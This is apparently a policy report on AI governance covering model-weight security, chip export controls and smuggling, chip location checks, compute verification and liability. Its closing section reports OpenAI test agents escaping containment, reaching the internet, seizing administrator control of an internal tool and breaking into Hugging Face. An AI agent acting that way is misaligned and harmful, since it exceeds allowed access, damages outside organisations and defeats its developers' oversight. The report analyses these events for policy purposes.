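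A four-month lead helps only as much as people can fix software flaws in that time. Suppose the partners found 5,000 serious flaws and programmers could fix 500 a month. They would fix 2,000 before the lead ran out, leaving 3,000 that the first attacker with a comparable model could exploit. Users must also install each fix. In this example, progress is limited by the number of people fixing software, so paying more of them would achieve more than another month of restricted access.

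There is no evidence of how much harm the programme prevented. More than 100 signatories of an open letter in August, including OpenAI and Anthropic, still thought defenders had only a "limited window", according to CBS News' *OpenAI, Anthropic, tech leaders warn of "limited window"*.

The head start put companies outside the programme at a disadvantage. A small hospital benefits when a partner repairs a common operating system, but it couldn't use Mythos to check its own unusual software. Security companies in the programme could offer customers something their competitors couldn't. The June directive hurt defenders more than Anthropic's own restriction had, because it took the model away from the people using it to find flaws, at least until the government let trusted partners back in.

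### Research, scrutiny and open rivals

Strong security makes research harder, including safety research, because some researchers need to examine a model's internal workings and rules that keep staff away from the weights can prevent this. For models that automate AI research, Anthropic recommends controls strict enough to stop even a company's chief executive from misusing them. Restricting access also weakens outside scrutiny, because it leaves fewer people able to contradict the company.

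Most of this work, however, can be done without a copy of the weights, as long as researchers can run the model. *AI Security Priorities* describes hardware that would keep the weights inside while still letting people use the model. Assessors who work on a company's premises and equipment can already test its models without holding the weights. Academics who can't get an invitation lose more from restrictions on the weights. Secrecy about a company's defences is easier to remedy. The company could show them to an outside assessor in confidence, and the assessor could publish the security level they reach. That would also settle the dispute between Anthropic and the people who rated it from outside.

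Another objection is that securing a model's weights protects very little once a comparable open-weight model appears. The EU's Code reflects this by exempting a model from its security commitment if a more capable one is available for download. Weight security therefore delays others' access to a model's capabilities, and the length of the delay depends on how far open models lag behind. If a model finishes training in January, goes on sale in April and has an open equal by October, a thief who steals it in January has it nine months before the open equal appears, compared with one month for a theft in September. Security is most valuable early, while the developer is still using the model only internally.

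US officials disclosed in December that leading AI companies had found weaknesses that threaten some of the encryption in use today. Several large technology companies urged organisations to switch to newer methods as soon as possible. Until organisations switch, stealing the model that found the weaknesses could be very valuable. But a spy might not need the model. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that technical know-how is spread across code, documents and people's heads, and that someone can pass on some of it in a short conversation. A limit on outgoing data that delays the theft of 2 terabytes by weeks would not prevent such a conversation.

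## Export controls on AI chips

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, argue that compute is easier to govern than data or algorithms because chips are physical objects that a spy cannot copy like model weights or ideas. Large data centres draw so much electricity that they are hard to hide. A chip in one company's building is not available to another. Officials can count chips and measure their speed, and only a few companies can make the best ones. Nvidia designs most of them, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures nearly all of them, and the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the machines that print their finest circuits.

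Training a frontier model also takes a great many chips. Take a chip that can perform 10^15 operations a second, roughly the speed of Nvidia's H100. If it averages 40 per cent of that speed for 100 days, it performs

10^15 × 0.4 × 86,400 seconds × 100 days ≈ 3.5 × 10^21 FLOP

A training run of 10^26 FLOP, California's threshold, therefore needs about 29,000 of these chips for 100 days. Training Grok 4, the largest run on Epoch AI's list, would have needed about 145,000 to finish in the same time.

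Running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training one. A 2-terabyte model fits in the memory of 25 H100s, plus a few more for working memory. Export controls might keep a rival from training a frontier model, but they can't stop someone who has stolen or downloaded one from running it.

### From performance limit to end-user check

The US Commerce Department scores each chip by multiplying its speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each number it works on. An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores about 15,800. Exporters need a licence to send China any chip that scores 4,800 or more, and some chips that score less.

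The exporter applies for the licence and tells the department who will buy the chips and what the buyer will use them for. The department normally refuses licences for the most powerful chips. Under a rule from January 2026, it decides case by case for chips that score below 21,000 and stay under a limit on memory speed.

| Nvidia chip | Approximate score | Sales to China in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
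| H20 | 2,400 | The US allows them under licence, but China has restricted imports |
| H200 | 15,800 | The US decides case by case; Nvidia has stopped selling them |
| B200, from the Blackwell generation | 36,000 | The US refuses them |

The controls depend on the destination as well as the chip. In 2024 and 2025, a seller could generally send H100s to Malaysia or Singapore without a licence if the buyer was not a Chinese company, so a smuggler only had to get the chips there and ship them on to China.

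The last safeguard is a visit to check that the chips are where the buyer said they would be. Prosecutors allege that one group kept "dummy" servers, non-working replicas, to show inspectors after the real ones had left for China, according to *CEO linked to Megaspeed charged with conspiring to divert Nvidia chips* (2026). An inspector who only counted servers would not have detected the replicas. A device that reports a chip's location would be harder to fake.

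### How the rules have changed

The first broad controls, in October 2022, covered chips that were both fast and able to exchange data quickly with other chips. Nvidia responded with versions of its chips for China that computed just as fast but had slower connections. A year later the Commerce Department stopped considering connection speed, which brought those versions under control, and Nvidia designed the H20 in response.

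A limit on computing speed does not restrict how fast a chip moves data in and out of memory. The H20 has about 15 per cent of the H100's computing speed but faster memory, which suits it to running models rather than training them. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) reports that China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s before the United States began to require a licence for them in April 2025. Together those chips had the computing power of about 220,000 H100s. The United States relented in July, and China then restricted imports of the H20.

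The Biden administration had also planned to cap exports to most of the world, but the Trump administration withdrew that rule in May 2025, just before companies had to comply. In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell H200s to China, and the government prepared to license the sales. The Wire China (2026) noted that the Justice Department revealed Operation Gatekeeper on the same day as Trump's announcement. The government was prosecuting people in connection with the smuggling of the same type of chip.

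Nvidia has since told investors to expect no revenue from China, although it made $2.4 billion there last quarter from less advanced chips, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026).

Congress may soon tighten the rules again. The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reported on 9 December that the House's final version of the annual defence bill contained three measures on chips. Congress had not yet passed the bill.

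- The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. It would give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips, and it is also aimed at Chinese companies that rent chips in foreign data centres.
- The Chip Security Act would require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips shipped abroad.
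- The MATCH Act would restrict the sale and servicing of chipmaking equipment from companies such as ASML and Tokyo Electron. Allied governments would have 150 days to bring their own controls into line.

The Commerce Department already refuses to license Blackwells for China, so the ban would mainly stop a president from changing that policy. A Chinese developer could still train a large model on H200s if the department licensed enough of them and China let them in. The developer would need about 29,000 H200s for the run of 10^26 FLOP, compared with about 13,000 B200s, and would pay more for electricity and networking.

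### How many chips smugglers have moved

Nobody keeps a record of smuggled chips, so researchers extrapolate from the cases that come to light. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) estimated that smugglers took about 140,000 chips into China in 2024, but thought the true number could be anywhere from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. The newsletter ChinaTalk extended that estimate to 2025.

Epoch AI used two methods to estimate how much AI computing power had been smuggled into China. The first started with the publicly alleged cases from 2024 and 2025, which total about 282,000 H100s in computing power. Epoch AI reduced this total because some accusations may be false and some chips may never have reached China, then increased it to account for undetected smuggling. The second method multiplied the number of sellers in China, between 38 and 150 in 2024, by the number of chips each might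 sell in a year, from about 200 to 12,000. The first method gave a central estimate of about 530,000 H100-equivalents and the second about 700,000. Combining them gave 660,000, roughly as much compute as xAI owned at the end of 2025.

| Estimate | Period | H100-equivalents | 90% range | Runs of 10^26 FLOP these chips could do at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 103,000 | 13,000 to 599,000 | 4 |
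| ChinaTalk | Up to the end of 2025 | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million | 16 |
| Epoch AI | Up to the end of 2025 | 663,000 | 294,000 to 1.6 million | 23 |

(CNAS's figure is lower here than in the text because many of the chips it counted were older and slower than the H100.)

The three estimates agree fairly well, but they are not independent. ChinaTalk started from CNAS's figure, and Epoch AI took its method for counting sellers from CNAS, so a mistake by CNAS would affect all three.

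Estimates of the share of smuggling that gets noticed are mostly guesswork. Epoch AI's central assumption is that a quarter is noticed, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. A hypothetical 150,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China in known cases would imply a true total of just under 190,000 if investigators notice 80 per cent of smuggling, and 1.5 million if they notice 10 per cent.

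Customs records provide a more independent check on smuggling estimates. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. At the prices in the largest smuggling prosecution, the difference would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents. Countries' trade figures often disagree for innocent reasons, but a sixfold gap in one product on a known smuggling route is hard to explain that way. The gap makes the lowest estimates less plausible.

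Smuggled chips are less useful for frontier training than all these totals suggest, because a training run needs its chips close together, or at least linked by very fast connections. One seller told reporters that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time. In one case that ended in a plea deal, 1,776 H100s are believed to have reached China, and they would need about four and a half years to complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP. Small lots like these are more useful for experiments and running models for customers.

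The largest alleged scheme, however, involves servers made by Supermicro, an American company, and accounts for about 141,000 H100-equivalents, half the total on Epoch AI's list. If one buyer received even a fifth of them, it would have nearly enough for the run.

### Megaspeed and the Nvidia hearings

Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025. When Nvidia catalogued the company's servers, it found the equivalent of about 86,000. Most of the missing 50,000 seem to be Blackwells, so together they would have the computing power of about 111,000 H100s. Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none of the missing chips are in China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

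On 8 December 2026, American prosecutors charged Shuwei Shao, a Chinese executive, with conspiring to divert servers to China. Inquisitr's *US charges Chinese executive Shuwei Shao with conspiring to send Nvidia servers* (2026) reported that the indictment also names two former officials of a US server maker. Prosecutors value the servers at about $2.5 billion and allege that Shao used his companies to hide orders placed for Megaspeed and for customers in China. No court has yet tested these claims.

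The new charges also suggest that the smuggling estimates may count some chips twice. Epoch AI counted Megaspeed and the $2.5 billion Supermicro case separately because they appeared to involve different companies. If all of Megaspeed's missing chips were in the servers covered by the indictment, the total for known cases would fall from 282,000 H100-equivalents to about 171,000. The overlap is probably smaller because, according to earlier reporting, Megaspeed bought from other suppliers.

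Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, once said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion" (quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia employee implicated in escalating AI GPU smuggling scandal*). On 1 December, House investigators questioned Huang for more than 11 hours, partly about a relationship with a former Megaspeed executive whom US officials suspect of ties to Chinese intelligence. According to the committees' summary, Huang answered "I do not recall" 138 times and "I don't know" 122 times (PBS News' *Nvidia CEO Huang said he did not know or could not recall* (2026)).

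Two days later, Huang told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman (2026), in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). His admission settles that smuggling happens, but not how much. In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) said he believed Nvidia had never supplied restricted chips to a buyer it thought was passing them on to China or would do so. That could be true of a company that checked its customers carefully or of one that avoided finding out. A Republican senator has therefore demanded the Commerce Department's letters to Nvidia, which would show what officials had told the company (Gioino (2026), in *‘Troubling and potentially telling’*). After an earlier smuggling case implicated an Nvidia employee, authorities said they were not investigating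 the company itself, Tom's Hardware reported.

Huang also argued that no company can stop smuggling alone. This is self-serving but probably right, because the profits are large and the penalties uncertain. In February 2026 the Commerce Department fined Applied Materials, which makes chipmaking equipment, $252 million for illegally shipping $126 million of it to China (Fortune (2026)). If someone smuggling $100 million of servers faced a similar fine, twice the value of the goods, and had a one in four chance of getting caught, the expected fine would be $50 million. Smuggled servers can sell for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price, so the profit before other costs would be $50 million to $100 million. Prison is a stronger deterrent, but only for people the United States can arrest.

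### How much compute China has

According to Epoch AI's analysis of customs records and production data, 72 per cent of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, including the chips that China makes itself. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives China a higher share because it adds chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, which American rules generally allow. It puts China's total at 2.8 million H100-equivalents (90 per cent range 1.8 million to 4.8 million), or 14 per cent (9 to 24 per cent) of the roughly 20 million in the world at the time.

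Epoch AI's central estimate is that smuggled chips make up roughly a third of the compute inside China. The controls therefore fail to stop a lot of smuggling, but the United States still has about seven times as much compute.

It is harder to establish how much of that gap the controls caused. China's six leading AI companies earn only about a tenth as much AI revenue as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, so they would probably have bought fewer chips even without the controls. But they spent $18 billion on a deliberately weakened chip in little more than a year, and buyers of smuggled chips pay well above the normal price, so Chinese developers clearly want more compute than they can get.

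### How far behind Chinese models are

In January 2026 Epoch AI compared American and Chinese models on an index that combines many benchmarks. Since 2023, Chinese models had taken an average of seven months to match the best American ones, with lags ranging from four to 14 months. The comparison excluded private American models, so the gap between the companies' best internal systems may be larger. The blogger's comparison of GLM 5.3 with Mythos 5 would put this summer's lag at the short end of that range.

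A sevenfold difference in compute is consistent with a seven-month lag. If training becomes ten times as efficient each year, which is Epoch AI's best guess, a developer with a seventh of the compute can match a given model about ten months later. If efficiency only triples each year, matching it would take about 22 months, and Chinese developers are catching up faster than that. One reason may be distillation. A company that trains on Claude's or GPT's answers benefits from compute that an American company paid for, and chip controls don't prevent this.

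### Whether the controls help or backfire

Supporters say the controls slow Chinese developers and so give American ones time to be careful. Critics say they push China to build its own chips and its developers to make better use of limited computing power. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, who has a commercial interest in selling chips to China, told the Senate that America is best served when the world's AI runs on American technology.

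The evidence on China's chip industry so far mostly favours supporters of the controls. Huawei, China's leading AI chipmaker, will produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, according to Epoch AI, and that figure could fall to around 1 per cent by 2028 if Huawei cannot get foreign memory chips. Its large data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has an estimated 7 per cent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2, the world's largest.

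Refusing to sell Nvidia chips to China leaves Huawei with more customers, as critics say. In 2024 Huawei reportedly made 200,000 of its Ascend 910B chips, while China legally imported about a million Nvidia chips (Epoch AI). Without those imports, many buyers would have turned to Huawei. But Huawei needs equipment and memory to make more chips, and separate controls restrict both. A government that banned chip sales but allowed sales of chipmaking equipment would give China both the reason and the means to replace Nvidia, so the MATCH Act may matter more in the long run than the ban on Blackwells.

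China's restrictions on the H20 further weaken the critics' case. Its government rejected a chip that the United States was willing to sell, which suggests that it wants a domestic chip industry regardless of American policy. It has good reason to want one, since China is, by Epoch AI's estimate, 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to disruptions in chip supply.

The efficiency argument usually rests on DeepSeek, which reported that the final training run of its V3 model, the basis for R1, cost only about $5.6 million. DeepSeek is an imperfect example, because its parent company, the investment firm High-Flyer, had an unusually large stock of chips. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* notes that only four other companies in China, all major technology firms, had as many at the time. Scarcity does give developers a reason to economise,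 and the speed at which Chinese models catch up is consistent with the critics' view. But DeepSeek published many of its methods, and American companies can apply them to far more chips, so efficiency helps Chinese developers match the previous year's best models cheaply but does not necessarily help them take the lead.

### Whether a slower rival makes anyone safer

Export controls can make an American developer safer only if it uses its lead to take more care. There is little evidence that developers do this. OpenAI's two-week halt to some training in the summer and Anthropic's six-week delay to its next model's pretraining were both much shorter than a seven-month lead over China. But OpenAI's halt came after the Hugging Face breach, and nobody has shown that either company would have continued without a pause if Chinese developers had been closer.

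American companies also race one another, and export controls don't slow any of them. Suppose the leading developer is seven months ahead of its closest Chinese rival and one month ahead of its closest American rival. Tougher controls might extend its lead over the Chinese company to 14 months, but it could still pause for only a month before the American company caught up.

Export controls could make Chinese developers less careful. Monitoring like OpenAI's takes a lot of computing power, so a developer that is short of chips has more reason to skip it, unless China's own safety rules require it. But its models will also be weaker than they would have been, so they can do less damage. If the controls keep the number of frontier developers small, fewer companies need to follow a safety rule for it to work.

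The strongest safety argument for the controls is that they give the American government time to write rules for its own developers without worrying that China will overtake them. Congress would have to act quickly, because the proposed ban on Blackwell sales is guaranteed to last only 18 months, and most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after it became law. If Congress passed the defence bill this month and the SAFE AI Act next year, the ban could expire before government evaluators had started work inside any company.

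## Monitoring where chips are and what they are used for

Once a chip leaves the United States, officials depend mostly on what buyers and sellers tell them about it. Researchers have proposed checks that would require less trust, covering the chip's location, the customers who rent its computing power, and the calculations it performs.

| Check | What someone measures | Who sees the result | State in December 2026 |
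|---|---|---|---|
| Location | How quickly a chip answers a signed message | The chipmaker, and a regulator if the law requires it | Early prototype; Nvidia's version is optional |
| Customers | Who rents chips, and for how many hours | The cloud company, and a regulator if the company reports it | Companies hold the records; no US rule makes them report large training runs |
| Computation | Whether a data centre's declared work matches traces of what it did | An inspector, possibly from another state | Research designs |

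### Measuring distance by delay

Nvidia builds a secret signing key into each Blackwell chip during manufacture. In a location check, a trusted server at a known address sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with the key, and the server times the reply. The number is new each time, so replaying an old answer would fail. A replica server with a copied serial number would also fail because it has no key.

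Light travels about 200 km per millisecond in optical fibre, and the signal has to go both ways:

maximum distance = 200 km × round trip in milliseconds ÷ 2

A reply within 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,000 km of the server. The chip is probably much closer, because cables rarely run straight and it needs time to sign. Such a reply to a server in Singapore would rule out mainland China, since even the island province of Hainan is almost 2,000 km away. But Hanoi is only about 140 km from the Chinese border, so a server there would need a reply within 1.4 milliseconds to rule out China.

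A slow reply to a location check proves very little, because the chip may be in China or the connection may be congested. The check also doesn't show who is using the chip or what for.

Avellar and Grunewald (2026) report in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that a rudimentary version has already worked on Nvidia's H100. They estimate that the chip's software would cost under $1 million and the servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, and they think the method could be in use within about a year. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) also rated the method highly feasible but estimated that it would take two to four years.

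Smugglers could defeat the location check by taking control of one of the trusted servers or by using a faster connection than the regulator assumed. Radio signals, for example, travel at nearly 300 km per millisecond, which would stretch the 1,000 km limit to 1,500 km. They could also extract a chip's key with laboratory equipment, leave a decoy at the approved address to answer messages, and move the real chip to China.

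*GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) proposes defeating decoys by identifying chips from tiny manufacturing differences instead of keys. A program makes different parts of a chip race to update a shared counter, and the order in which they reach it varies from chip to chip. Tee and Happel ran the program 480 times on 24 Nvidia H200s. One run identified the right chip 98.8 per cent of the time, and taking the better match from two runs identified it every time.

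This was a small test, and a regulator would have to tell apart far more chips, some of them old, hot or recently moved. Timing may be the harder problem. Each run took about 2.9 seconds, so a variation of 1 per cent, or 29 milliseconds, could hide 2,900 km of distance.

A cruder safeguard is to ask owners to produce their chips. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that officials pick serial numbers at random and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to ship those chips to a nearby American embassy or consulate. If a company had diverted 10 per cent of its chips, a random request for 30 would have a 96 per cent chance of including at least one missing chip. Embassy staff would need training to spot replicas and swapped labels.

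Location checks do not work while chips are in transit or in a warehouse, because a chip has to be running and online to respond. Officials therefore need a register of which chips should be responding, and from where, so that a lack of response serves as a warning. If Megaspeed's 50,000 missing chips had been registered, officials could have started asking questions when the chips failed to come online.

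### The Chip Security Act and Nvidia's software

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026, according to American Compass, a conservative think tank. The measure is now in the pending defence bill.

Even if the bill becomes law, chips may not have to report their location. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), the version that the bill's House sponsor offered in June, would let the Commerce Secretary choose among several methods, including delay-based checks, regular inventories at the customer's site, and statements from an American company that keeps control of the chips. The Secretary would have a year to issue a final rule, could set different requirements for different regions, and could waive them if they put American chipmakers at too great a disadvantage against foreign rivals. The December text may differ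 in detail.

In the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), a self-described non-expert, objects that the bill calls for "periodic" inspections, which need not be surprise visits. The objection is sound, because smugglers who know when inspectors are coming have time to set up replicas, as prosecutors say they did in the Supermicro case. One defendant in that case also allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection.

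Nvidia is developing its own location checks. According to The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling*, the checks would estimate a chip's location from the delay in its communication with Nvidia's servers, about as precisely as other internet services locate a device. Customers would choose whether to install the software. Honest customers could use it to prove where their chips are, but smugglers would not install it.

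This software weakens the industry's claim that a mandate is impractical. In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that, according to Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, Nvidia's reaction in private was "yeah, of course we can do this". Foster has nothing in writing and Nvidia did not comment, but Nvidia is unlikely to think the feature impossible, since it is building it.

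### Checking who rents the chips

A Chinese developer that can rent chips abroad doesn't need to smuggle them. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers and report any who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. The department did not finish the rule before President Biden left office, and President Trump revoked the executive order behind the reporting requirement in January 2025.

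Export rules still did not directly cover cloud access in July 2026, according to Avellar and Grunewald. An American company may need a licence in narrow cases, such as knowingly helping a Chinese company train a model for use in weapons of mass destruction. The defence bill would make the Commerce Department require a licence for remote access to AI chips, according to Chris McGuire, a former White House official cited in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026). Cloud companies would then have to know who their customers really are.

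Cloud companies could easily notice a large training run. A run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 70 million chip-hours on H100s at 40 per cent of full speed, which would cost about $140 million at $2 an hour. The bill alone would not show whether the customer had trained a model or served one to millions of users, so the company would have to ask which.

Avellar and Grunewald suggest that cloud companies report large customers' total computing use twice a year, to the government or to accredited auditors. Reporting twice a year is too slow to stop a run that lasts 100 days. A customer could also split the run among providers. If five companies each supplied the chips for 20 days and the customer moved the partly trained model from one to the next, none would see more than 2 × 10^25 FLOP. Avellar and Grunewald therefore want cloud companies to share information, as banks do to detect fraud.

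Reporting by cloud companies does not cover a developer that owns its data centre. Chip sellers do have to check their customers, and the Commerce Department's guidance forbids them to "self-blind" by avoiding information about a buyer. But Nvidia is not liable for what resellers do with its chips unless it knows that they intend to divert them.

### What banks' customer checks catch and cost

For decades, banks have had to identify customers and report suspicious payments, and the results are discouraging. In *Global Shell Games*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman posed as customers and emailed more than 3,700 firms in 182 countries that set up companies for clients. In 48 per cent of replies, the firm did not ask for proper identification, and in 22 per cent it did not ask for any. These firms are not banks, but their checks matter here because a shell company is the obvious way to rent chips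 under a false identity.

The Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large American banks, surveyed 19 of them about their work in 2017. The banks spent about $2.4 billion on these checks, reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed 640,000 reports of suspicious activity. At the median bank, law enforcement followed up on about 4 per cent of reports. If that share held across all 19 banks, law enforcement followed up on about one alert in 600.

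*Anti-money laundering: The world's least effective policy experiment?* (Pol, 2020) estimated that compliance costs worldwide are more than 100 times the criminal money that authorities recover. The banks had an interest in stressing the burden, and neither study could count the crimes that the checks deterred.

Cloud companies will probably do better than banks at finding suspicious activity. Criminal payments look like millions of ordinary ones, whereas few customers place a $140 million order for computing, so cloud companies could investigate each order of that size properly. But they may do no better than banks at finding out who is behind a shell company, which matters most for enforcing a ban on Chinese customers.

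### Checking what a data centre computes

Someone who wants to know whether a developer is respecting a limit on training needs evidence about the calculations themselves. Much of the research on this goes back to Shavit (2023), in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?*, named after a language model from DeepMind. Shavit proposed a procedure with three main steps:

1. Chips occasionally record a *hash* of the model weights in their memory. A hash is a short code that changes if the data change but does not reveal them.
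2. The developer keeps a record of the training, including the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model.
3. An inspector repeats parts of the training and checks that the results match the hashes.

The inspector can repeat a random sample of the computing instead of all of it. If a developer divides its record into 10,000 equal parts and falsifies 100 of them, an inspector who repeats 300 parts at random has about a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one false part, using 3 per cent of the original computing. In practice, chips can add numbers in slightly different orders, so repeating an honest part may not give exactly the same result. The inspector therefore has to tolerate small differences, which a dishonest developer could try to exploit.

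The scheme also depends on chips that record their work accurately. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) concludes that security features inside chips would offer the most transparency about how the chips are used, but pose unsolved technical problems. An insecure chip might have to be replaced, and a state may not trust chips that a rival's companies supplied.

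Two newer designs are meant to avoid this problem. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) moves the monitoring to the connection between a data centre and the outside world. Equipment there would hash and time-stamp all traffic in both directions, and the operator would later have to show that its declared work accounts for that traffic. An operator could try to evade this by carrying data in and trained model weights out on disks, so inspectors would also have to check what people bring in and out of the building.

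The other design adds a secure processor to each AI chip and seals both in a tamper-resistant case. These devices could confirm that a training run stayed below an agreed size. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests that if only a few devices were available, states could use them only to run agreed safety tests on finished models. This narrower use would need far less new hardware, but it would reveal nothing about models that a state kept secret.

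There is no public record of anyone using any of these methods to verify a frontier training run.

### Whether rival states could rely on the checks

Inspectors who visit only declared data centres can miss undeclared ones. Avellar and Grunewald note that international nuclear inspectors in Iraq relied heavily on inspecting facilities and missed a secret weapons programme in the late 1980s and early 1990s. A state could likewise open its best-known data centres to inspectors and train a forbidden model elsewhere, using smuggled chips or domestically made ones such as Huawei's, which Nvidia's location checks would not cover.

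Intelligence agencies might find a secret data centre by looking for its power lines and cooling equipment, since a site with 29,000 H100s draws roughly 40 megawatts. A state could spread the chips over smaller sites, but the training would probably be slower and more people would know about it. Baker and colleagues therefore include whistleblower programmes among their verification methods.

Existing techniques could probably support an agreement to declare large data centres and count the chips in them. They are not ready to support a strict limit on training, because a state could not yet prove its own compliance or another state's cheating. Testing the methods on export controls first, as Avellar and Grunewald propose, would expose their flaws while less depends on them.

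### Surveillance, security and lost customers

A location check that is accurate to within hundreds of kilometres reveals little about a chip's owner. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a secure chip that could reveal even less by measuring its own distance from a server without identifying itself, then reporting only that it is in an allowed area. The register is a bigger threat to privacy because Huizenga's text would let the Commerce Department record the location and current user of every covered chip abroad. A foreign hospital or ministry may reasonably not want to be on that list.

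The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* warns that attackers could exploit the tracking feature to compromise the systems the chips power. Any new software that communicates over the internet adds some risk, but the June text does not direct the Commerce Secretary to require new hardware or a "kill switch" for disabling chips remotely. A feature that only signs a number and returns it gives an attacker much less to exploit.

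Chipmakers also fear losing foreign customers, and they have some evidence. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged tracking and shutdown functions in its H20 chip. Nvidia denied building such functions. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, replies that location checks would let the United States approve more exports, because officials could tell whether the chips stayed where they were sent. This argument is plausible for buyers in Malaysia or the Gulf who would otherwise struggle to get a licence, but less so for those who can already buy freely, unless the government offers them something in return. In his text, Huizenga asks the Commerce Department to consider looser export rules for chips with these features.

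The checks would do little about chips already abroad. The June text applies when someone exports a chip or transfers it within a foreign country, so a chip that stays with its current owner would not be covered. Nvidia could offer those owners a software update, but whoever holds smuggled chips would not install it. These chips would matter less over time. If the world's AI computing power doubles every year, chips sold before the rule takes effect will provide at most an eighth of the total three years later.

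## Liability, insurance and whistleblowers

Liability changes what a developer pays when something it built does harm, whereas chip controls limit what it can build. A developer that expects to pay for harm has a reason to prevent it, and officials don't have to work out which precautions it should take.

### Negligence and strict liability

Suppose a precaution costs $20 million and cuts the chance of a $5 billion accident from 2 per cent to 1 per cent. It prevents $50 million of expected harm, so taking it saves money on average for a developer that would have to pay for the accident.

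Under a *negligence* rule, victims must show that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this caused their loss. Under *strict liability*, the developer pays even if it was careful. Either rule rewards the precaution in the example, provided the court finds out about it. But in a negligence case the victim's lawyers must identify the missing precaution, and few outsiders know how a company contains its agents. A developer that takes every reasonable precaution pays nothing for the accidents that still happen, so negligence gives it no reason to run fewer dangerous tests. Strict liability gives it a reason, but may also discourage useful work.

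| Claim | What the victim must prove | Difficulty when an agent acts without instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Careless conduct that caused foreseeable harm | There is no settled standard of care for testing agents |
| Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities | The activity is abnormally dangerous and caused the harm | Courts apply this to work such as blasting, and would have to extend it to AI |
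| Strict liability for defective products | A defect in a product caused the harm | An unreleased model may not be a product |
| Federal hacking law | Intentional access without permission, and a resulting loss | No person intended the access |
| California's hacking law | The defendant knowingly gained access without permission, or caused it | The company may not have known |

Even a released chatbot may not be a product under American law. George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026) explains that if it is one, product liability law applies, which is well developed and, to some, "highly punitive". The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states had to adopt by 9 December 2026, treats software, including AI, as a product and lets people claim for injuries from defective software without proving carelessness. But it compensates only individuals, so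 a company like Hugging Face couldn't use it. In 2025 the European Commission abandoned a companion proposal that would have made it easier to prove negligence involving AI.

### The lawsuits over Hugging Face

Hugging Face, the obvious plaintiff, had not sued OpenAI by the end of September. It had instead asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing, and The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it* pointed out that nothing forced OpenAI to provide it.

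The nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) was the first to sue OpenAI over its agents' breach of Hugging Face. Its complaint, filed in San Francisco and dated 29 September, alleges that OpenAI broke California's computer crime law. LASST seeks no damages, only its legal fees and an order forbidding OpenAI to knowingly enter other people's systems, directly or through its agents. *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the complaint relies on section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code. That section, in force since January, bars a company that developed or used an AI from arguing in its defense that the AI "autonomously caused the harm".

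This removes an excuse, but LASST must still prove that OpenAI *knowingly* accessed Hugging Face's computers or caused the access. Its best evidence is the order of events in the complaint. OpenAI's agents reached the internet by 26 May and took administrator control of an internal software tool on 26 June. OpenAI took the tool offline on 5 July and resumed the tests two days later, and the agents broke into Hugging Face that week. If the dates are right, OpenAI should have foreseen another escape, which is close to what a negligence claim requires. The sequence is weaker evidence that OpenAI knew its agents would enter somebody else's system.

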